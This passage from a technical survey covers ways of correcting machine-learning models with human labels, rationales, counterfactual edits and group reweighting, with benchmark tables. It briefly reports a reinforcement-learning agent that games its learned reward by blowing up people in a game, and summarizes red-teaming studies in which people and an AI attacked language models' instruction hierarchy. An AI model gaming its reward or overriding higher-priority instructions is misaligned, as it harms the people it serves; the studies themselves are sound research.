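Familiar images tend to score near zero. People label the k images with the highest scores, and the classifier and the detector for "none of these" then train together on

classifier loss (familiar and labeled shifted images) + α · detector loss (familiar against "none of these")

with α = 10. One round of labeling was enough in their experiments.

In the main experiment, the familiar images are CIFAR-10 photographs. The deployment mixture is 40% more CIFAR-10 photographs, 50% photographs with random noise added, and 10% images of unknown classes, such as textures. Bai and colleagues do not mention recruiting annotators, and these benchmark images already have labels, so the "human feedback" was presumably free of mistakes. The last column of the table below shows the share of texture images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar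 images.

| Labels | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy (noisy photographs) | Textures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.84% | 75.05% | no trained detector |
| 100 | 95.03% | 86.62% | 22.16% |
| 500 | 94.70% | 89.96% | 7.50% |
| 1,000 | 94.33% | 90.31% | 4.91% |
| 2,000 | 94.42% | 91.09% | 3.60% |

The first 100 labels brought most of the gain. Only 57 of them were for noisy photographs, which made up about 0.2% of the classifier's training images. In the cow-and-camel example, a weight this small would have had no effect. Here it raised OOD accuracy by more than 11 points, and ID accuracy never fell by more than about half a point, so recognizing noisy photographs hardly conflicts with recognizing clean ones. But the test photographs have the same kind of noise as the labeled ones, so they are ID relative to the correction.

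The rule for selecting images matters less for accuracy than the labels do. With 1,000 labels on randomly chosen images, OOD accuracy was 89.22% and ID accuracy was 94.84%. Selecting images by gradient instead raised accuracy on noisy photographs (OOD) by about one point and lowered it on clean ones (ID) by half a point. Gradient selection helped the detector more, cutting the share of textures it accepted from 9.45% to 4.91%.

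Labels also protect against large drops in OOD accuracy. Outlier Exposure, an older method, trains a model to treat auxiliary images as unfamiliar. When Bai and colleagues used the unlabeled mixture as the auxiliary images, with house numbers as the unknown class, accuracy on noisy photographs fell from 75% to 38%. ID accuracy stayed at 94.7%, so testing only on familiar images would not have revealed the drop.

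Bai and colleagues also prove that the classifier's error on covariate-shifted inputs is at most the best achievable error on those inputs, plus a penalty for how much the gradients on the familiar and labeled shifted examples differ, plus terms that depend on the sample sizes and the best achievable ID error. The bound does not limit how much the correction reduces ID accuracy. It also does little to explain the selection rule, since labeling the images whose gradients differ most from those of the familiar images would seem to increase the penalty.

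### Reweighting groups that the model gets wrong

When the failures belong to a known group, people can label each example's group, and developers can then give the rare groups more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, do this for only the last layer of a network. They train the whole network as usual, freeze the other layers, and fit a new last layer on a small labeled set with equal numbers of examples from every group.

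This can work only if the frozen layers already represent the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested that for the waterbirds task by replacing the backgrounds with plain gray. A network trained on images in which background and bird type always matched had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on the gray ones. It had learned what the birds look like but relied mostly on the background.

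Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network to minimize the loss of the worst group. It keeps a weight q_g for each group and adjusts the weights throughout training:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · loss on group g), then rescale the weights to sum to 1

Groups with high loss gain weight at a speed set by the constant η, so the mixture shifts toward the groups on which the model currently does poorly. Group DRO needs group labels for the full training set, whereas last-layer retraining needs them only for the small balanced set.

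The table below gives accuracy in percent before and after each method. The averages weight the groups roughly as the training data do, so they measure in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The accuracies before each method differ because the two teams tuned their own baselines.

| Task | Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | Last layer | 98.1 → 94.2 | 74.9 → 92.9 |
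| | Group DRO | 97.0 → 93.5 | 63.7 → 91.4 |
| Blond or not, in celebrity photographs (CelebA) | Last layer | 95.3 → 91.3 | 46.9 → 88.3 |
| | Group DRO | 94.9 → 92.9 | 47.8 → 88.9 |
| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | Last layer | 82.8 → 82.1 | 65.9 → 74.7 |
| | Group DRO | 82.8 → 81.4 | 66.4 → 77.7 |
| Toxic or neutral comments | Last layer | 92.1 → 87.2 | 55.6 → 70.1 |

Average accuracy fell in every row, while worst-group accuracy rose by 9 to 41 points. The small groups have little effect on the average. In the waterbirds data, birds on the "wrong" background make up 5% of the training images, so a gain of 20 points on all of them adds one point to the average. Accuracy on the other 95% falls when the model stops using the background as a cue, and this lowers the average by more than one point.

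Mixture weights have little effect when a network can fit every training example, because a loss of zero is optimal for any mixture. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on CelebA with standard settings, and with or without group DRO, the networks reached at least 99.9% training accuracy in every group and 41.1% worst-group test accuracy. When a strong penalty on large parameters kept the networks from memorizing the data, worst-group test accuracy was 86.7% under group DRO and 37.8% under ordinary training.

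A fixed set of weights can also fail where group DRO succeeds. On MultiNLI, sampling all groups equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below that of ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues give an example in which no fixed weights lead training to the model with the lowest worst-group loss. One model has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, a second has 1 and 0, and a third has 0.6 on both. For any weights, one of the first two models has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, so training never selects the third.

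Some researchers had reported gains from last-layer retraining even when the retraining set was as imbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining itself helped. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 1:20 to 1:1 in both the original training and the retraining data, while holding the amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, so most of the benefit comes from the group proportions. Equal groups aren't always best, though, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

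A higher worst-group score does not prove that the model has stopped using the spurious cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that the retrained models were still susceptible to spurious cues.

### Questions written to fool a model

People can also search for failures through *adversarial data collection*, in which they see a model's answers as they write new examples and try to make it err. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this method by randomly assigning workers to fool a BERT model, fool an ELECTRA model or write questions with no model present. Each worker read short Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions about each and highlighted the answers. Workers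 trying to fool a model earned a bonus of 15 cents for every question it got wrong.

They made one training set from the BERT group's questions that had fooled the model and another from a random sample of all the group's questions. A third set came from the workers who saw no model. All three had the same number of questions per passage, about 11,300 in total. The table below shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference after RoBERTa, a different language model, was trained on 23,100 original examples plus each set. The last two columns are simple averages of the published scores over three older adversarial test sets and over 12 other question-answering datasets.

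| Training data | Original test questions (ID) | Adversarial sets | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 73.5 | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| + questions written without a model | 73.0 | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| + random sample of adversarial questions | 72.8 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| + only questions that fooled BERT | 72.6 | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Adding the questions that fooled BERT raised the adversarial average by 10 points and lowered scores on 10 of the 12 other datasets. The SearchQA score, for example, fell from 39.7 to 28.2. One of the two gains was on DROP, another adversarially collected dataset. The ID score barely moved, so a developer who checked only the original and adversarial questions would have considered the correction a success.

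The random sample of adversarial questions improved performance on adversarial questions by the same amount, without the loss elsewhere. The harm in this comparison therefore came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. When BERT was the model being corrected, all three additions raised the average score on the 12 datasets, from about 20 to 29 with the questions that fooled it and to 35 with those written without a model. A weaker model can evidently gain from almost any extra data, though BERT gained least from the questions that fooled it.

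Changes in the mix of questions explain part of this. Workers had little reason to keep asking questions BERT could already answer. Among the held-out questions, 148 of those written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial sample and 50 among those that fooled BERT. Selecting for failures removed many ordinary questions from the correction data.

Some examples that a model gets wrong also contain little it could learn from. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyzes a simplified classifier trained on deliberately perturbed inputs, and defines hard examples as those that lack the reliable feature. The classifier can get these right only by memorizing them, and the paper proves that adding more of them does not improve accuracy on normal examples. These hard examples come from a mathematical model, but an unreadably blurred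 photograph labeled by a person would be similar.

### More rounds of collection

One round of collection captures the weaknesses of one model, and the corrected model may have others. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote examples to fool successively stronger models over three rounds, and the models became more robust over time.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) extended this to 20 rounds. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that either followed from it or did not. One group wrote with no model present, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Experts wrote a separate test of about 1,000 sentences on the same ten paragraphs, without trying to fool any model.

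Through the first four rounds, the classifier trained on sentences written without a model was the most accurate. By round 20, the one trained on sentences written against the updated model led with 84.4%, compared with about 79% for the earlier leader. People scored 93.2%. The sentences written against the updated model were more varied and contained fewer giveaways, such as wording that reveals the answer without the paragraph, but they cost about twice as much each.

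Twenty rounds improved in-distribution accuracy, defined relative to the correction data, but the gain did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On HANS, a test for shortcuts based on shared words, and on sentence pairs from unfamiliar genres, all three corrected classifiers scored about the same as the uncorrected one. Ten paragraphs may be too few to teach a classifier anything general about how sentences relate.

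Newer work on language models also reports gains against attacks. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a training set for teaching models to follow higher-priority instructions when other instructions conflict with them. In its evaluation, 127 people attacked GPT-5-Mini and a version trained for robustness, refining their attacks over repeated attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version. The attacks were new, but the tasks came from IH-Challenge itself, so the evaluation doesn't test whether the gains extend to new tasks.

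Varied examples seem to help even when no person writes them. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), an AI model generated the attacking prompts. Raising the number of different prompts per harmful behavior from 1 to 16 cut the strongest attack's success rate against Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%. Llama3-8B's helpfulness score stayed at about 0.4.

### Removing a behavior without teaching the concept

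Labeling bad cases can stop a behavior without teaching the model what people wanted instead. In a small computer game called *Humans*, the player drills through obstacles so that people can walk off the right edge of the screen. A yellow bar grows with each rescue, so the reward function an agent learned from labeled recordings of good play mostly responded to the bar. Blowing up a person covered the bar with a large yellow frowning face, which scored even higher, so the agent blew people up.

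The system made the correction automatically by labeling high-scoring frames from the agent's own play as unrewarded and learning a new reward function. An agent trained on the new function saved almost everyone.

A follow-up experiment tested both reward functions on edited frames. When the bar grew without a rescue, the average score was 0.58 before the correction and 0.60 after. When a rescue happened but the bar stayed still, both functions gave scores near zero, even with 720 negative examples. Those examples all came from real play, where a rescue never happens without the bar growing, so they could not separate the two. Adding as few as 40 edited frames that showed a rescue with a frozen bar, labeled as rewarded, raised the score for such rescues above zero. With these positive examples, the score for the bar alone also fell from 0.52 to 0.19, although no frame of that kind had a negative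 label.

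## Adding human explanations and counterfactual examples

People can also show a model which evidence to rely on in text and photographs, much as the edited frames did in *Humans*. They can mark the words that justify a label, edit an example just enough to flip its label, or describe in a sentence what the model gets wrong. Marks usually add a term to the loss, edits add training examples, and descriptions can change the weights of existing examples.

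### Marking the evidence

The *classify-and-extract* method of Katakkar and colleagues adds a second loss that penalizes the model for tagging the wrong words as evidence. Learning to tag can change how the shared network represents a review, but the classifier still receives every word as input.

*Extract-then-classify* gives the classifier only the words extracted from a review. Before training the classifier, it trains two other networks. The first learns to predict the label from the whole review, and its outputs are used to score each word's importance. The second uses those scores to decide whether to keep or drop each word, with a penalty for disagreeing with the human marks.

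Katakkar and colleagues trained the pretrained language models BERT and ELECTRA on 1,200 film reviews. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds. "Labels" means training without marks, "C&E" means classify-and-extract, and "EtC" means extract-then-classify.

| Test data | BERT, labels | BERT, C&E | BERT, EtC | ELECTRA, labels | ELECTRA, C&E | ELECTRA, EtC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
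| Film reviews (ID) | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Film reviews edited to reverse the verdict | 89.3 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| Short film-review excerpts (SST-2) | 77.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |

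With extract-then-classify, ELECTRA's ID accuracy on film reviews stayed level while its accuracy on Yelp reviews rose by 15.7 points. It had previously misclassified 21% of the Yelp reviews, so the marks must have fixed at least about three-quarters of those errors. Testing only on film reviews would have missed this improvement.

However, extract-then-classify slightly lowered both models' accuracy on tweets. Differences in vocabulary may partly explain this. Of the words that annotators marked in film reviews, 78% also occur in the Yelp reviews but only 31% in the tweets. But vocabulary can't be the whole reason, because BERT gained 14 points on the Amazon reviews, which contain 46% of the marked words, and lost 2 on the film-review excerpts, which contain 65%.

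Marking every review may be unnecessary. With classify-and-extract, ELECTRA reached 84.5% accuracy on Yelp when only 300 of the 1,200 reviews were marked, and 84.6% when all of them were. On Amazon, ELECTRA was more accurate with 300 marked reviews (79.0%) than with 1,200 (75.5%). BERT was also more accurate on tweets with fewer marked reviews (77.8% against 73.2%), which Katakkar and colleagues suspect comes from how the two losses were combined. Marks also helped an older linear classifier, whose accuracy rose from 55.7% to 74.8% on Yelp and from 75.2% to 79.1% in-distribution.

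### Why marks did not help with inference

The same methods did not help with *natural language inference*, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Katakkar and colleagues trained on 6,318 marked pairs and reported F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases into one number out of 100. Classify-and-extract lowered ELECTRA's score from 96.0 to 95.0 ID and from 86.5 to 81.9 on the matched part of MultiNLI, which covers other genres of text. Extract-then-classify lowered the scores further, to 85.4 and 77.1. For BERT, classify-and-extract made little difference on either test.

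Katakkar and colleagues offer an explanation based on vocabulary. Annotators marked 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, but 80% of those in the inference data. "Amazing" is praise in almost any review, whereas "dog" might be evidence of implication in one pair and of contradiction in another. If nearly every word is sometimes evidence, the model can't learn a short list of words to rely on from the marks.

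The 80% figure counts a word if anyone marked it even once, and common words had many chances across thousands of short pairs, so it doesn't show that annotators marked most of each text. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, measured the share of words marked within each text. It was 21% in e-SNLI, the source of these inference pairs, and 46% in a set of short film-review excerpts. Annotators therefore marked words quite selectively within each inference pair. The part of the explanation that still holds is that a word's value as evidence depends on the sentence it is compared with.

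The unmarked words also matter more in inference. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) replaced all the words in the training texts except the human-identified evidence with random ones. On film reviews, this lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 10 points ID but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. On inference pairs, it lowered BERT's accuracy by 6.2 points ID and by between 2.3 and 5.5 on other datasets. Much of what surrounds the evidence in a review seems to be useful only for film reviews, while the context in an inference pair also helps on pairs from other datasets. This would explain why extract-then-classify, which discards the context, did so badly on inference.

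It doesn't explain the loss under classify-and-extract, which keeps every word, but another finding of Katakkar and colleagues might. They measured the overlap between premise and hypothesis as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Over whole sentences, the average overlap is 0.25 when the premise implies the hypothesis and 0.16 when it contradicts it. Over the marked words alone, the figures are 0.30 and 0.09. The marks make word overlap look like a better cue than it is, and a model that learned this cue would fail on contradictions that reuse the premise's words. Katakkar and colleagues did not test directly whether their models had learned it.

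Nor is inference a lost cause for marks. Katakkar and colleagues acknowledge that Joe Stacey and colleagues obtained gains on inference, both ID and on MultiNLI, by using marks to guide the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to the network's internal representation. Kamp and colleagues tested this approach more widely, with the loss

L = L_task + L_attention

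where L_attention measures how far the last layer's attention weights are from the human marks. They trained four models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of six datasets. Average scores rose in only 6 to 8 of the 14 cases, depending on the model.

One of their tasks was to detect whether a sentence makes an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. Compared with training without marks, BERT's F1 score rose by 1% on familiar topics and by 14% on new ones. None of the other three models showed a reliable gain on new topics, so the result may depend on details of BERT. In hate-speech detection, using the words marked by at least one annotator mostly worked better than using only the words marked by all of them. This is another reason to doubt that marks fail because annotators mark too many words.

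### Editing an example until its label flips

Marks on a text show where the evidence for its label is, while an edit shows what would have to change for the label to change. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers 65 cents per text to edit film reviews to reverse their verdict, keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The original and edited reviews together are called *counterfactually augmented data*.

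Editing weakens spurious cues without anyone having to name them. Suppose the word "horror" appears in 80 negative reviews and 20 positive ones. Workers edit all 100 reviews to reverse their sentiment but leave "horror" in place, since a horror film can be good or bad. The combined data then contain 100 negative and 100 positive reviews with the word, so it no longer predicts sentiment.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton compared training on about 1,700 originals and their edits with training on 3,400 originals. These are BERT's accuracies in percent:

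| Test data | Originals only | Originals and edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews (ID) | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Tweets | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The ID loss is small enough to be due to chance, since the test set had only 488 reviews, and three of the five kinds of model tested gained ID accuracy. On Amazon, Yelp and Twitter, the edits raised accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the edits were added to 19,000 original reviews without replacing any, BERT's ID accuracy stayed at 93.2%.

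Human editing seemed to matter as well. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues also used automatic style-transfer methods to reverse the sentiment of reviews. BERT models trained on human edits were 4.9 to 21.5 points more accurate on Amazon reviews than those trained on automatic edits. However, those methods predate current language models, which edit text far better.

Inference was again harder. With 8,300 training pairs, replacing most of the originals with edits lowered BERT's ID accuracy from 77.8% to 73.5%. Accuracy on pairs with an edited premise rose from 44.6% to 64.6%, but these pairs resemble the correction data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on the same edited set and on equally large samples of unedited pairs. The edited set gave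 no advantage on MultiNLI, whose pairs resemble neither the originals nor the edits.

Adding the edits worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than adding the same number of fresh examples. Huang and colleagues point to the edited set's lower variety. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, against 60,200 in unedited data of the same size, because an edited pair repeats most of its original. Since editing a pair takes workers about as long as writing a new one, the researchers saw no obvious value in paying for such edits as training data.

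### Edits that change too few features

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains these mixed results with a linear model. A small version has three features, two sound and one spurious, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus independent noise with variance 1. An ideal editor changes both sound features to match the new label and leaves the spurious one alone. In the combined original and edited data, the spurious feature is then uncorrelated with the label, and least squares gives it no weight.

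If the editor changes only one of the sound features, however, the other also becomes uncorrelated with the label, and the model ignores it too. The resulting accuracies, in percent, are:

| Training data | Spurious feature still works (ID) | Spurious feature is pure noise (OOD) | Spurious feature reverses (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 96 | 88 | 72 |
| Edits to one sound feature | 84 | 84 | 84 |
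| Edits to both sound features | 92 | 92 | 92 |

Complete edits lower in-distribution (ID) accuracy by 4 points but raise out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy under either shift. Incomplete edits lower ID accuracy by 12 points and also lower OOD accuracy, unless the shift is severe enough that the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. Joshi and He prove more generally that incomplete edits can be worse than no edits when the edited features contain too little of the information about the label.

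They then looked for the same problem in real edits, sorted by type, such as inserting words or replacing single words. After training on insertions, RoBERTa scored 79.3% on pairs that differed by an insertion, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of unedited pairs. On pairs that differed by a negation, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on unedited pairs. Training on more types of edit raised accuracy on MultiNLI, even with the same number of examples.

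Training on one type of edit can also help with others. In a task of yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on single-word replacements also raised accuracy on all four other types of edit. The account is therefore best read as a warning that an edit helps on unfamiliar inputs only to the extent that it changes the features that matter for those inputs.

Coverage may also explain why the benefit of edits depends on the amount of data and the model. On inference, edits helped on MultiNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, presumably because larger sets of unedited pairs contain more of the sound features, while workers keep making the same kinds of change. With the full set of edits, BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI, against 59.7% without them, but RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. A stronger model may already be able to use the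 features that the edits leave out, and so have more accuracy to lose.

Editors can introduce spurious cues. They often turned an implied sentence into a contradicted one by adding "no" or "not", so negation predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in the original data. On MultiNLI pairs with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Huang and colleagues had also found that edits lowered accuracy on a test of negation.

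Looser edits may work better than narrow ones. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), a language model rewrote reviews more freely while staying close to the originals. These rewrites improved sentiment classification both ID and OOD, and in some settings they beat human edits. Adding more counterfactuals is less effective. In *CREST* (2023), adding machine-written counterfactuals equal to 4% of a film-review dataset raised accuracy on every OOD dataset, but when the amount reached 85%, OOD accuracy had begun to fall.

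### Describing a failure in a sentence

People have to mark or edit many examples individually, but one description can cover a whole type of failure. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) built a tool that shows a user which images of one class a model gets right and which it gets wrong. The user then completes a sentence about what the misclassified images have in common, such as "forest" for misclassified waterbirds.

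CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, then splits the training images of that class at a similarity threshold into D_> (more like the description) and D_< (less like it). The system retrains the last layer of the classifier to minimize

max(L(D_>), L(D_<))

where L is the average loss. This resembles group DRO, but the groups come from a phrase and CLIP instead of a label on every image. If the classifier does badly on waterbirds in forests, those images dominate the loss until it does about as well on them as on other waterbirds.

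Lee and colleagues had 26 non-experts describe failures on the waterbirds task and on hair color in CelebA. The non-experts spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. Accuracies are in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.0 | 63.4 | 95.4 | 31.1 |
| Ordinary training, classes balanced | 95.2 | 48.6 | 93.4 | 65.8 |
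| Clarify, mean over participants | 84.1 | 69.8 | 93.2 | 83.7 |
| Clarify, best participant | 90.7 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 88.8 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 88.1 | 81.3 | 91.8 | 89.2 |

*Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, an earlier abstract on the same system, reports an average gain in worst-group accuracy of 7.3% across the two datasets, while the 2024 paper reports 17.1%. The gain depends heavily on the baseline. On CelebA, it is 53 points over ordinary training but 18 points over training with balanced classes, which requires no descriptions.

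On Waterbirds, participants' descriptions raised worst-group accuracy by a mean of 6 points and lowered average accuracy by 12. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often waterbirds appear on land in actual use. The best participant's description raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points and lowered average accuracy by only 5, so the choice of phrase matters a good deal. The means also somewhat overstate the benefit, because each participant could submit several phrases and Lee and colleagues counted only the one with the highest worst-group accuracy, which a developer without group labels could not identify.

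The loss in overall accuracy can be much smaller. Lee and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of 31 failures in ImageNet, such as sliding doors on cars, which a classifier had learned to associate only with buildings. Retraining raised accuracy on the affected images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. They used ImageNet's validation images both to find the failures and to measure the gain, so the improvement might be smaller on new photographs.

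People may not be needed to find failures as well known as those on waterbirds. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) detects the affected images by checking which predictions flip when the input changes slightly. Using these detections to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, though the setup differed from Clarify's. Automatic methods are less dependable on larger datasets. When Lee and colleagues retrained on ImageNet using automatically found keywords, accuracy on the affected images fell slightly.

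Descriptions can correct text classifiers too. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to apply written rules such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". The model computes separately whether a rule applies to an input and what to output if it does, which should limit the loss of accuracy on other inputs. Adding one to seven rules raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on particular slices of a sentiment dataset. Fine-tuning could require as many as 100 labeled examples to match a small set of rules.

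### Explanations for larger language models

Recent experiments on larger models mostly use explanations written by another AI model. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, with or without an explanation from GPT-3.5 before each answer. Explanations lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets but raised it by more than 40 points on all four math datasets. They helped most where the model trained on answers alone was least accurate.

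The drop in accuracy on easier tasks may come partly from how training weights explanations. If the training loss is averaged over all tokens (word pieces), a 2-token answer with a 98-token explanation gets 2% of the weight. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared this pooled loss with averaging the answer and explanation losses separately and adding them. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged 73.4% on five Chinese-language tasks after training on labels alone. Adding AI-written explanations lowered this to 70.5% with the pooled loss but raised it to 77.0% with separate averages.

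Those scores are ID, but Shi and colleagues also tested OOD performance by training models on every task except one and testing them on that one. Adding explanations to the labels improved performance on the unseen task. This fits the film review results, where the benefit appeared mainly on unfamiliar data. However, the ID losses and OOD gains come from separately trained models, so together they do not measure a trade-off.

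Tests of AI-written counterfactuals give a similar picture to the human ones:

- In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), adding automatically checked edits raised ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% and accuracy on counterfactual pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. The larger gain is on the kind of example that the correction supplied.
- *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used human-written counterfactuals as the OOD test. Training on AI-written ones generally helped with topic classification but hurt on English inference, the task on which Huang and colleagues had found no benefit.
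- In *Macro* (2026), one source of AI-written counterfactuals lowered ID accuracy on two datasets by 0.8% and 2.2%, while a better source raised it on both.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) is the clearest parallel to Joshi and He, though it studies a different task. It trained four open language models to report whether a piece of outside information had influenced their answers. Training only on suggestions from users made reports about suggestions more accurate but reports about other kinds of information less accurate. Training on several kinds of information partly carried over to kinds the models had not seen.

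Results from current language models therefore give some support to the need for varied counterfactuals. The evidence that *human* marks and edits improve OOD accuracy is older and narrower. The large gains on Yelp and Amazon come from linear classifiers, BERT, ELECTRA and other small networks trained on at most a few thousand film reviews. Clarify's figures come from retraining the last layer of an image classifier. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that counterfactual training data for large language models has received little attention. The early gains may not carry over to stronger models, since RoBERTa lost accuracy where BERT's stayed about the same.

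## How fine-tuning on corrections changes behavior on other inputs

Labels, marks and edits specify what a model should do on particular inputs. Training on them adjusts weights that the model also uses for other inputs, so its behavior can change on those inputs too. The size of this side effect depends on which weights change and by how much.

### Feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues explain one such side effect, *feature distortion*, which arises in networks with pretrained earlier layers and a new output layer. The earlier layers turn an input into features, and the output layer turns the features into an answer. Developers can freeze the earlier layers and train only the output layer (*linear probing*), or train all the layers at once (*full fine-tuning*).

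The analysis uses a network with two linear layers: a matrix B that maps the input x to features Bx, and output weights v that combine the features into a prediction. Gradient descent changes the rows of B only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so an input perpendicular to all of them keeps its pretrained features. Full fine-tuning fits v to the changed features of the training inputs, but the network also applies v to the unchanged features of perpendicular inputs.

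A small example shows how much this can matter. The true function is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂. The network has a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has set (b₁, b₂) to (1, 1)/√2, about (0.71, 0.71), which is the right direction and only needs scaling. The output weight v starts at 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 2.

Linear probing changes v until vb₁ = 2, which gives v = 2√2, or about 2.83. The network then correctly predicts vb₂ = 2 on the new input (0, 1).

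Full fine-tuning minimizes the same loss, (vb₁ − 2)², but changes b₁ as well. With very small steps, the weights follow

dv/dt = 2(2 − vb₁)b₁

db₁/dt = 2(2 − vb₁)v

db₂/dt = 0

Multiplying the equation for v by v, and the equation for b₁ by b₁, gives the same right-hand side. So v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, and v² − b₁² never changes. It starts at 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. Training ends when vb₁ = 2, so b₁ = 2/v and

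v² − 4/v² = −1/2

The solution is v ≈ 1.33, with b₁ ≈ 1.51. Because b₂ is still 0.71, the prediction on (0, 1) is 1.33 × 0.71 ≈ 0.94, less than half the right answer. Linear probing increased v more, but here part of that increase went into b₁, which doesn't affect the prediction on the second input.

Stopping early doesn't help, because v rises steadily from 0 to 1.33 and the prediction on (0, 1) is never better than 0.94. Starting v at a better value improves the prediction. If v starts at 2, the same calculation gives a prediction of about 1.48. If v starts at 2.83, the training error is already zero, so training changes nothing and the prediction stays at 2. This is the reasoning behind *linear probing then fine-tuning* (LP-FT), which trains the output layer alone before training the whole network.

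Kumar and colleagues prove a general result for training inputs that cover only some of the possible directions. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's out-of-distribution loss becomes negligible compared with full fine-tuning's. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has the lower in-distribution loss because it can reshape them to fit the training data. The theory therefore predicts a trade-off between the two methods.

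### Frozen and fine-tuned networks on shifted images

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction by adapting pretrained networks to six image datasets and measuring OOD accuracy on ten shifted test sets. The table shows some of the results, in percent, with linear probing labeled "Frozen".

| Training images → shifted images | ID: full | ID: frozen | ID: LP-FT | OOD: full | OOD: frozen | OOD: LP-FT |
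|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings (DomainNet) | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.6 | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Some species → other species of the same animals (Living-17) | 97.1 | 96.5 | 97.8 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL, another photograph collection | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a close re-creation | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
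| Satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe | 56.5 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average over all datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

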